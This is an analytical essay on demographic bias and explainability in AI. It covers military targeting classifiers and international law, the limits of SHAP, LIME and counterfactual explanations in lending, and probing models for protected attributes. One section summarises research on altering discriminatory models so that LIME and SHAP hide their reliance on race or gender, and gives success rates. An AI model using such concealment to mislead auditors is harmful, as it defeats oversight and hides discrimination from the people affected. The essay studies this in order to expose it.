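The principle of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose methods that minimise harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The principle of proportionality forbids attacks that they expect to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage.

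None of these rules makes sex, age or ethnicity a ground for attack. But where most fighters are young men, age and sex help predict who is fighting, so training rewards a model for using them to find fighters. Ethnicity, dress and location can also be predictive if a conflict divides a country by group or region.

### A classifier that is 95% accurate

Suppose an army uses a model to screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants and 9,900 are civilians. The model classifies 95% of each group correctly. It therefore flags 95 of the combatants and misses five. It also flags 5% of the civilians, which is 495 people. Of the 590 people it flags, only 16% are combatants:

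P(combatant | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.161

The model is wrong about five out of six of the people it flags, because civilians outnumber combatants by 99 to 1. If combatants made up 10% of the population, the same model would be right about 68% of the people it flagged. A commander who knows the model's accuracy but not the share of combatants in the area cannot tell how likely a flagged person is to be a combatant.

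Now suppose that all the combatants are young men, and that 2,000 of the civilians are too. The model might spread its mistakes evenly, or it might have learned to treat being a young man as a sign of being a combatant.

| | Civilians | Wrongly flagged if errors are even | Wrongly flagged with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 450 (22.5%) |
| Everyone else | 7,900 | 395 (5%) | 45 (0.6%) |
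| Total | 9,900 | 495 (5%) | 495 (5%) |

Both versions are 95% accurate on civilians and 95% accurate on combatants, so those two figures alone would not distinguish them. With the shortcut, a young male civilian is about 40 times as likely as other civilians to be on the list.

The shortcut relies on a real pattern, since one in 21 young men here is a combatant, compared with one in 100 people overall. But an army that treated every young man as a combatant would be wrong about 20 out of every 21.

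### Documented and hypothetical cases

Most published work on demographic bias in military AI describes what could happen. SIPRI's report is based on existing literature, five interviews and a February 2025 workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. It identifies two ways bias can lead to harm.

One risk is misidentification. If developers train a system on data in which groups of young men with weapons are the enemy, it might flag men who are hunting or firing guns at a celebration. Programmers must also choose proxies for what a targetable person looks like, and SIPRI considers this choice especially prone to bias when the enemy wears no recognisable uniform. If the press publishes more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones, a system trained on online images may be more likely to classify Black people as threats.

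A system can also fail to detect people. One trained without images of people in wheelchairs might not detect them. An army that estimates civilian presence from phone activity will miss people without phones. If 40 of a building's 100 residents have no phone, a commander would judge proportionality using a figure of 60. Such errors can grow during a war, as more people acquire disabilities or civilians change how they move around, because the training data no longer match the population.

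Bruun and Bo (2025) argue in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that bias threatens compliance with the rule on precautions more than compliance with other rules. This seems right, because the rule concerns what planners do before an attack. If a planner could have discovered that a system was unreliable for young men, relying on it anyway looks like a failure to verify the target.

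The best-known reported case is Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza. In 2024 +972 Magazine, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the system marked people as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, told diplomats at the United Nations that the human check was to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence.

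The magazine's sources put the system's error rate at about one in ten of the people it marked, far lower than in the example above. But the example shows why checking a target's sex is a poor safeguard. If the model's errors were spread evenly among civilians, a reviewer who rejected everyone who was not a young man would remove 395 of the 495 civilians from the list. If the model used the shortcut, the same check would remove only 45, because the reviewer and the model would be relying on the same proxy.

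People made this mistake before they had such models. In 2012 the New York Times reported that American officials counting deaths from drone strikes in effect treated all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved otherwise. If developers trained a model on records like these, the labels treated as correct would include this shortcut.

### Who needs to understand the model?

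Unlike a refused borrower, who gets a letter, someone on a target list gets no notice, so they cannot contest the classification or change their circumstances to get a different one. The 1977 protocol requires armies to warn civilians of attacks that may affect them when circumstances permit, but a warning to leave an area doesn't explain why anyone is a target. Explaining the criteria publicly would also help real combatants evade them. Arguments for explanation that depend on the affected person using it are therefore weak before an attack, although survivors and relatives may still be owed an account afterwards.

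The argument from accountability still applies to commanders, to the officials who review weapons before use, and to investigators. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its user therefore does not know exactly who or what it will strike, or when. The ICRC concludes that the commander must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The commander can do this only if strict limits on the weapon's targets, area and duration keep the number of possible outcomes small.

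The ICRC argues that if users cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon system's output, they lack control over its effects, which may make the weapon indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful. It wants a treaty to ban such opaque weapons, along with any that target people directly.

The ban on indiscriminate weapons concerns where a weapon's effects fall, not whether anyone understands how it works. A landmine, which the ICRC counts as a simple autonomous weapon, is easy to understand but explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. A missile defence system might hit only missiles even if nobody could fully explain it. Opacity is a reason to doubt that a commander can anticipate a weapon's effects, but enough testing in a narrow setting might remove that doubt. Most autonomous weapons now operate in such settings. According to the ICRC, armies typically use them against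 missiles, radars and warships, where civilians are absent, and a person can usually intervene.

An operator defending a ship against a missile has no time to read an explanation, so the understanding has to come from training and from tests before deployment. There is time when software proposes human targets hours or days ahead, and an army that allows only 20 seconds for each proposal has usually chosen that pace.

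Investigators do not face such time pressure, but they need records. To find out whether the model flagged a man because of his age or clothing, they would need the version used at the time, the data it received and a record of what its operators saw. They could then change one entry in the data and rerun the model, as researchers have done with mortgage applications. If the army has since retrained the model without keeping a copy of the old version, it may have unintentionally destroyed the evidence.

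### American policy and the UN talks

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, including traceability. This meant that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable. The department's January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 required autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also called for realistic testing and for controls that trained operators could readily understand. Under the directive, many of these weapons needed approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

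These policies place the duty to understand roughly where the argument from accountability places it. But they are internal rules that the department's leaders can revise without new legislation, and the directive let a senior official waive the approvals for urgent military need. The department also decides how much understanding counts as "appropriate".

International talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have produced more detail but no binding rule. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of December 2025, would prohibit anyone from using an autonomous weapon whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Under the draft, states "should" also take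 measures against unintended bias, including bias in datasets, and ensure through testing and training that people understand what a weapon can and cannot do.

By July 2026 the draft also required such weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC welcomed this but regretted that the text did not ban weapons that target people. In its statement to the experts, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the new terms and the references to bias.

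The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records states arguing over those terms at the last session. Australia wanted to require only that weapons be "adequately" predictable and explainable, enough to inform human judgement. The United Kingdom wanted a system's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. It took "traceable" to mean that one can reconstruct a system's history, data and decision logic, and thought "explainable" covered this. Ukraine wanted states to have a firm duty to reduce bias, since it regarded this as part of the precautions that IHL already requires.

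On 3 September the chair revised the requirement that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. According to the United Nations transcript, the new text asked states to ensure that these "can be understood", because it is difficult to ensure that anyone actually understands something. The new standard is easier to verify, but a weapon could meet it even if its operator did not understand the weapon.

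The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey said that the text created no new legal obligations and should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. An outside investigator could therefore expect little help from the report.

The treaty's review conference then had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Countries failed to agree on treaty negotiations because the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous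 weapons* (2026). The United States and China have declined to join a separate declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

### Are testing and human judgement enough?

A defender of opaque models could argue that IHL is about whom an attack hits, and that testing measures this directly. An army could test a model in realistic conditions, report its errors separately for each group, restrict it to places like those in the tests and have a person decide on every attack. This is London's argument about medicine, applied to civilians' lives instead of patients'. The argument is strong for weapons that target missiles or warships.

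Test results are weaker evidence for models that classify people. A hospital can usually find out later whether a patient had cancer, but after an attack nobody may ever establish whether a man who was killed was a fighter. The labels used in testing may then be the opinions of earlier analysts, so "95% accurate" would mean only that the model agrees with those analysts 95% of the time. If they treated young men as suspects, a model with the same prejudice would score well.

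Human judgement helps most when the reviewer has separate evidence. Suppose reviewers assess each of the 590 flagged people independently and are right about 90% of them. About 86 combatants and 50 civilians would remain on the list, so more than a third of those approved for attack would be civilians. Reviewers who defer to the model would do worse. At 20 seconds per case, one reviewer could approve all 590 in under three and a half hours.

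A system's performance on small groups is difficult to test. If it fails to detect 10% of wheelchair users, a test that includes only 20 wheelchair users has a 12% chance of revealing no failures.

Testers also have to know which groups to compare. Suppose that in the example 400 of the 2,000 civilian young men live in one district, and the model wrongly flags 370 of them. It flags only 80 of the other 1,600, the ordinary 5%. A comparison by age and sex would show an error rate of 22.5% for young men, and the army might conclude that the model was unreliable for all of them. The real fault is a learned feature that combines age, sex and location. A test that also separated the results by district would expose it, but only if someone thought to run that test. If reviewers could find the feature inside the model, they would know which test to run, and the commander could stop using the model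 in that district in the meantime.

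## Can explanations computed from inputs and outputs show what a model relied on?

Reviewers who cannot find a feature inside a model can still change its inputs and see how its predictions change. The most widely used explanation tools work roughly this way. They produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model is trained. Many of these tools need only inputs and outputs, so a lender can use them on a model it bought from another company and cannot inspect. A feature attribution divides a prediction among the input variables, and a counterfactual explanation identifies what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

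### Dividing a score among the variables

The best-known attribution method, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. For a model, the variables are the team, and the contribution of variable *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here *F* is the set of all variables, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *j*. The term v(S) is the expected score given only the applicant's values for the variables in *S*. The formula measures how much the expected score changes when *j* becomes known, averaged over every order in which the variables could become known. The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

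Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, postcode and group, each coded 0 or 1, and calculates

score = 10 × postcode

Everyone in postcode 1 belongs to group 1, everyone in postcode 0 belongs to group 0, and half the applicants live in each. An applicant with a 1 on both variables scores 10. The average is 5, so there are 5 points to divide. With two variables, the formula for postcode becomes

½ [v(postcode) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(both) − v(group)]

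v(nothing) is 5, and v(postcode) and v(both) are each 10. The answer depends on the remaining value, v(group), which is the expected score of someone known to be in group 1 whose postcode is unknown.

| How the method fills in the unknown postcode | v(group) | Postcode's contribution | Group's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all applicants, whatever their group | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| From applicants in group 1 only | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

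The first convention varies the inputs independently. It correctly shows that changing the group entry alone would not change the prediction, but it relies on nonexistent cases, members of group 1 living in postcode 0. The second convention preserves the correlation between the inputs, so it includes only people who could exist. Among them, a person's group is as informative as their postcode.

If the formula were 10 × group, or 5 × postcode + 5 × group, every real applicant would still get the same score. The second convention would still give each variable 2.5, so its result cannot show whether the model uses group. The first convention can show this, but it gives group a contribution of zero in the original model, even though everyone in group 1 scores 10 and everyone else scores 0.

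Whether SHAP values show that a model "used" group membership can depend on whether the calculation preserves or breaks the correlation between group and the other inputs. A lawyer trying to prove that a lender fed group membership into its formula would want the version that breaks the correlation, while someone worried about stand-ins for group might prefer the version that preserves it. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, define SHAP in the form that preserves correlation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe a common version of the software that breaks it by replacing unknown values with values from a background sample. A lender that reports "SHAP values" without naming the version omits information that can change whether the model appears to have used group.

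### Fitting a simpler model nearby

Another popular method, LIME, approximates the opaque model with a simple one that need only be accurate for people like the applicant. It generates artificial applicants who resemble her, records the model's output for each, and finds the simple formula *g* that minimises

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

The squared term measures how far *g* departs from the real model *f*. The weight π(x′) gives close neighbours more influence than distant ones, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. The explanation consists of the weights in *g*.

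The weights LIME gives depend on the size of the neighbourhood it samples. Suppose a model's score is zero for anyone with below-average income and rises one point for each standard deviation above average. An applicant's income is 0.1 standard deviations above average. If LIME samples incomes evenly within 0.1 standard deviations of hers, it gives income a weight of 1. If it samples evenly within 1.0, the weight is about 0.57, because many of the artificial applicants have below-average incomes, where the score stays at zero. Both weights are valid, but they describe different sets of people.

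LIME also samples at random, so two runs can explain the same decision differently. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) give LIME their lowest rating for stability and rate SHAP much higher than LIME for faithfulness, though these ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

### The smallest change that flips the decision

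To find a counterfactual explanation, an algorithm searches for the input closest to the applicant's own that would have received the other decision. Consider again the small network that computed

h = max(0, 0.5 × income + 0.8 × postcode default rate − 0.6 × months at address)

and a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^−(2 − h)). The low earner from a postcode with many defaults had an *h* of 1.1, and so a probability of 71%. If the lender requires 75%, *h* has to fall to about 0.90. Any of these changes would be enough:

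| Change to one variable | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Lower default rate in her postcode | 0.25 |
| Longer at her address | 0.33 |
| Lower income | 0.40 |

If the algorithm can change all three variables at once, it can find an even closer input, at a distance of 0.18. The smallest explanation depends on how the lender measures distance and how many variables it lets the algorithm change. All of these explanations are true of the model, including the absurd one about earning less.

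A lender that mentioned only her time at the address would be truthful, but it would leave out her postcode, which needed the smallest change of any single variable.

The search also ignores how variables affect one another. If she moved to a slightly better postcode, her months at the address would start again from zero. Suppose this reset took her from average to one standard deviation below average on that variable. Her *h* would rise to about 1.5 and her repayment probability would fall to 62%, so following the advice would leave her worse off. Some researchers therefore recommend computing the effects of actions, such as moving house, instead of changes to single entries in a file.

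### When the methods disagree

In interviews for Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 22 of 25 data scientists said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

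To measure such disagreements, Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. For a neural network that assessed defendants' risk of reoffending from seven variables, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the variables in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on a German credit dataset, which has 20 variables.

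Some pairs of methods agreed well. LIME and SHAP, for example, had a rank correlation of 0.90 on images. The methods also often agreed on the top five variables for the reoffending data, but this is weak evidence of agreement because there were only seven variables to choose from. Any two lists of five must then share at least three variables, and two random lists share 3.6 on average.

The researchers then showed machine learning practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would trust if the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

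*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. A lender would then get fewer contradictory explanations. But two methods can agree and both miss a model's reliance on a proxy, so agreement does not show that either is right.

Explanation methods can disagree without either having failed, because they measure different things. SHAP compares an applicant with the average, while a gradient describes how the prediction would change if her circumstances changed slightly, so the two can give the same feature opposite signs.

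### What an attribution cannot establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) makes this point precise. Its theorems cover attribution methods that are complete (the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction) and linear (the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions). SHAP has both properties. Any such method can assign a variable the same contribution in two models, even though a small increase in that variable helps the applicant under one model and hurts her under the other.

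A model with one variable shows why. Suppose a third of applicants have low incomes, a third middle and a third high.

| | Low income | Middle income | High income | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Model B | 9 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

An applicant with a middle income scores 6 under both models, one point above average, so income contributes +1 in each. A pay rise would raise her score to 9 under model A and lower it to 0 under model B. Someone who saw only the +1 could not tell whether a pay rise would help or hurt her score.

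This is a serious problem for anyone who treats an attribution as advice. It matters less to an investigator who can query the model, because they can raise the income and see how the prediction changes.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of variables by importance can meet three requirements at once when variables are so closely related that equally good models rank them differently. The requirements are that the ranking be faithful to the model, stay the same when the lender retrains with a different random start, and put every pair of variables in order.

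To prove this, suppose income and the ratio of debt to income are closely correlated. One training run produces a model that depends more on income, and another run on the same data produces an equally accurate model that depends more on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. Therefore, no ranking that puts the two variables in order can be both faithful and stable.

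Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. When two correlated variables had equal effects on the outcome, retraining reversed their order about half the time. It is less clear how much the effects must differ for the reversals to stop. At a correlation of 0.9, a difference of 0.2 was enough in one experiment, but in another some reversals remained at a difference of 0.7.

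In their credit example, an applicant might get a notice citing insufficient income after one training run and excessive debt after another. They also conclude that a SHAP audit for proxies can be no better than chance when a proxy is closely correlated with a legitimate variable and about equally important.

The two training runs, however, produce two different models, which may rely on different variables. A notice that cites income can be correct for the model that refused the applicant, even if another model would have produced a different notice. In that case, the arbitrary part is the lender's choice of model. An audit of one model can be sound, but its result may not hold after the lender retrains.

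Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over 25 or more models and reporting a tie when two variables cannot be separated. This gives a stable account of what models trained on these data tend to rely on. But if a lender uses only one of those models to decide applications, the average may misdescribe that model. The lender could avoid this by basing decisions on the average of all the models' predictions.

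### Explanations from an interested party

The choice of convention matters most when the person choosing has something to hide. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer looking for faults wants the most revealing explanation, but a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may sue has a reason to prefer one that is hard to contest.

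In the postcode example, the bank could truthfully report postcode's contribution as 5, 2.5 or zero. It would get 5 by varying the inputs independently and 2.5 by accounting for the correlation between them. It would get zero by comparing the applicant only with other people in postcode 1, because they all score 10, as she does. An applicant who saw only the final figure could not tell that the bank had chosen among these methods.

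Bordt and colleagues argue that testing the explanations does not solve the problem. An examiner without access to the model can check only whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, while one with access could test the decisions directly and would not need the explanation. They conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the parties' interests conflict, and that a society unwilling to give companies this discretion should require interpretable models.

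A regulator could reduce the discretion by prescribing the method, the convention and the comparison group. This would be an improvement, but a lender could still build a model to deceive the prescribed method. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this by taking models that decided entirely by one sensitive attribute and altering them to hide this from LIME or SHAP. The table shows how often explanations of the altered models ranked a harmless variable first.

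| Data | Sole basis of the original decisions | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities | Share of White residents | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

In a second variant, which used two harmless variables, the deception worked less often against SHAP, in 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities. The models altered to deceive SHAP made the same decision as the originals in only 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the data, whereas those built to deceive LIME matched them every time.

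Both methods are vulnerable because they rely partly on a model's outputs for artificial applicants, who may not resemble any real ones. Comparing real decisions by race or gender would have easily exposed these models. Researchers are still working on defences, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

Few lenders are likely to go this far, because that would create evidence of intent to discriminate. Choosing a convenient convention is easier, and it makes intent much harder to prove.

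### Explanations that fit some groups worse

Even an honest lender may give some groups worse explanations than others. The usual measure of an explanation's quality is fidelity, which *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) defines as how precisely the explanation reflects the model's predictions. When the explanation is a simple model that imitates an opaque one, fidelity can be the share of cases in which both models make the same prediction.

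High average fidelity can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a lender has 900 applicants from a majority and 100 from a minority, and the simple model agrees with the real one for 97% of the majority and 77% of the minority. Overall fidelity is 95%, but 23% of the minority applicants get an explanation from a simple model that predicts a different decision from the one the real model made.

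*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports gaps in fidelity of up to 7% between subgroups in four datasets. By a separate measure, fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% below the average. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) compared six methods on three datasets and found disparities more often with some, including SHAP. A lender should therefore report fidelity for each group separately.

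These gaps also make it harder to use explanations as evidence of discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard describe two hypothetical loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. Both get the loan, but the explanations show the model penalising one more heavily for debt. The model may be weighing debt differently for the two applicants, or the explanation method may fit one group worse. To find out, an investigator would have to change the applicants' debts and run the model itself.

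### Tests on credit models

The most favourable evidence comes from tests designed for the notices that American lenders must send. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the research non-profit FinRegLab and Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford evaluated tools from seven companies alongside open-source ones. They checked, among other things, whether changing the variables a tool named moved the model's prediction more than changing variables picked at random.

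Some tools did this reliably, even for complex models. No tool was best for every purpose, and the results depended on how people chose and used them. Post-hoc explanations can therefore be useful, despite the failures described above. A careful lender can use them to find variables that mattered to a refusal, which is most of what an adverse action notice requires.

However, these were cooperative tests, in which the researchers wanted to know how well the tools worked. The tests also concerned named input variables, so a tool could pass without detecting a learned feature that stood in for race.

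### What would overturn a decision?

An accurate explanation may still be too weak to get a loan refusal reversed. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) set out four things an applicant might establish. They judge the lender by its own aims, which are to lend to people who will repay and refuse anyone whose chance of repaying is below its cut-off.

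| What the applicant establishes, strongest first | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| The decision is wrong about her: she would repay | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Correct data and correct probabilities would put her above the cut-off | Errors in her data, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
| The model decides wrongly about someone similar to her | A counterfactual explanation, or a rule that fixes the decision |
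| The model's probability is wrong for someone similar to her | LIME |

The two lower levels require a human intuition as well as an explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree trained on the German credit data. The tree rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have accepted her if she had asked for 38 more. LIME also indicated that a larger request improved her chances. Most people would think two almost identical applicants should get the same decision, and that asking for more should not help.

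When a model treats two similar people differently, the mistake may be accepting one rather than refusing the other. Suppose an applicant's true chance of repaying a loan is 20%, the model estimates it at 40%, and the cut-off for acceptance is 50%. The model gives a very similar person, whose true chance is 26%, an estimate of 52%, so the lender accepts them. The refused applicant can prove the difference in treatment, but the mistake was accepting the other person, and the lender could correct it without giving her anything.

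The same problem arises with Anchors, a method that finds a short rule under which the decision almost never changes. In another example, a tree refused all 83 training applicants who had a certain type of current account and wanted a loan for longer than 31.5 months. A person might think that good savings justify such a loan, and 10 applicants met both rules. The conflict suggests a mistake about at least one of those 10, but not necessarily about the applicant whose decision is being explained.

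Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can do more.

Suppose the lender retrains its model 100 times, making equally well-supported choices each time, and 70 versions refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. Either the 70 refusals or the 30 approvals are wrong, so a version picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

Conflicting predictions are a good reason to review the case, but they do not mean there is a 30% chance that the applicant deserved the loan. If refusal was correct, the 30 versions of the model that would have approved her were wrong. The conflict shows that the decision was partly arbitrary, which may be a fair complaint in itself, but it does not show which decision was correct.

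If a lender refuses a loan applicant after recording her salary incorrectly, and the same model approves her with the correct figure, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without questioning its own model. To use this evidence, the applicant needs to see the data about her and be able to test corrected values.

A lender's model can ignore relevant evidence, such as an applicant's signed contract for a better-paid job, because the lender's form has no place for it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decisions should rest on all the available evidence. They offer a proof that additional information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the lender's probabilities are accurate.

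The proof works for a cut-off of 50% but not for all others. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 200 applicants each have an 85% chance. It approves everyone, and 30 default. If the lender then learns that half have a 95% chance and half a 75% chance, it approves the first half, 5 of whom default, and refuses the second half, 75 of whom would have repaid. It makes 80 mistakes instead of 30. The lender may still be better off, because a default costs it more than a lost customer. The example does not change the basic point that a lender should consider relevant new facts about an applicant.

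### Explanations as a starting point

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they want only enough evidence to trigger a review of a decision, while Freiesleben and colleagues want enough to justify reversing it. If a refusal would become an approval when the applicant asked for 38 marks more, that is enough to trigger a review but not to justify a reversal.

The papers also differ over discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical objections aside, so a decision can be correct by their definitions even if the model relied on race to predict repayment. Huang and Grote would let an applicant complain on the basis of a counterfactual that changes only her race, even if a smaller change, such as a slightly higher income, would also have changed the decision.

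It is hard to choose the right counterfactual. A model might refuse a Black woman, and still refuse her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. An investigator who changed one attribute at a time would miss this. Three attributes with two values each give seven combinations of changes to test, and five give 31.

Huang and Grote propose letting applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows which ones are worth asking. The limit is needed because people could use unlimited questions to copy the model or infer private information. Asking their own questions would weaken the lender's control over what applicants find out, which is Bordt and colleagues' main concern. But it would be less useful for detecting proxies, because an applicant could not tell from the model's answers alone whether her postcode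 was standing in for race.

A counterfactual can also help someone find stronger evidence. Huang and Grote imagine a man whose vegan diet leads a hospital's model to predict that he is likely to develop chronic fatigue. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case causes too much iron. Once he learns that his diet determined the prediction, he knows which medical record to produce. That record is the kind of overlooked evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues think can overturn a decision.

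To find errors in the data, both papers recommend asking people to check their records, which is simpler than giving them an explanation. If a bank has recorded an applicant's debts incorrectly, she can point out the error when the bank shows her the record. She might never discover it from a counterfactual about her income.

### Do explanations help people notice discrimination?

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Jonathan Dodge and colleagues tested this in *Explaining Models* (2019) by asking online participants to judge the fairness of a model that predicted reoffending. Different explanations exposed different problems, and explanations of a single case, particularly those showing that the prediction would change with the defendant's race, revealed unfairness in that case better than descriptions of the whole model did. This supports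 Huang and Grote's interest in counterfactuals about protected attributes.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Navita Goyal and colleagues found that explanations helped participants recognise bias when a model used a protected attribute directly, but not when it used a proxy. In both cases, explanations tended to make participants agree more with the model's biased predictions. Telling participants about the model's bias and the link between the proxy and the protected attribute helped them recognise proxy bias and make fairer decisions.

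Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues found a related problem in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). Participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies with a model's help, and explanations highlighted the words that influenced the model. Participants overrode the model more often when the highlighted words were obviously gendered, but tended to accept its recommendations, including mistakes that followed gender stereotypes, when the words seemed relevant to the job. The explanations did not help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

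Such explanations can also mislead people with legal training. In a 2020 study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, a model for bail decisions used race and gender, but some of its explanations replaced these with correlated variables. These explanations matched the model's decisions closely and made participants much more willing to trust it.

A loan officer who sees "postcode" and "months at address" in an explanation is in much the same position, because both look like ordinary facts about credit risk. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that the officer would be more likely to notice a problem if the lender also disclosed how strongly those variables correlate with race.

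## Can protected attributes be found and removed inside a model?

A lender with full access to its model can search the numbers the model computes on the way to a prediction for information about race or sex, remove what it finds, and see whether the predictions change. This requires the model's weights, so a lender that only rents access to a closed model cannot do it. Researchers have tried this mostly on language models. Lenders do not normally use these as stand-alone credit models, but they might use them to read the text in an application.

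### Probe, intervene, compare

Investigators test whether a model encodes an attribute by training a second model, called a probe, to predict each person's group from the first model's internal state. The probe often uses a single direction, v, found by subtracting one group's average state from the other's.

An intervention then changes the internal state while the model is running. To remove a direction v of unit length from a state h, the investigator computes

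h' = h − (h·v)v

Here h·v measures how far the state extends along v, and the formula subtracts that much. Finally, the investigator compares the predictions before and after the subtraction. If they differ, the model was relying on something along v.

Suppose a lender's network has two hidden units, and groups A and B differ along the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). Two applicants are alike in everything except their group. The applicant from group A has the hidden state h = (2, 1), so h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Removing the component along v gives h' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The table compares two ways the network might compute a score from its hidden units, h₁ and h₂.

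| | Applicant from A | Applicant from B | Either one after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state | (2, 1) | (−0.4, −2.2) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Probe's reading, h·v | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Score if the network computes 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score if the network uses only h₁ | 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The probe identifies the group perfectly in both cases because it uses only the internal state, so its success alone doesn't show whether a network relies on group information. The network that computes 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ gives both applicants the same score, and removing v changes nothing. The network that uses only h₁ favours group A until the investigator removes v.

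A probe's failure to find a protected attribute is also weak evidence that the attribute is absent. Suppose members of group A are split equally between the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and members of group B between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so subtracting the averages gives no direction to remove. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B, and a later layer could learn an equivalent operation.

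Removal can also destroy information the lender wants, because networks often store features in directions that are not at right angles to each other. If income lay along (1, 0) in this network, removing v would turn (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48). A later unit that read income from the first number would receive only 64% of it.

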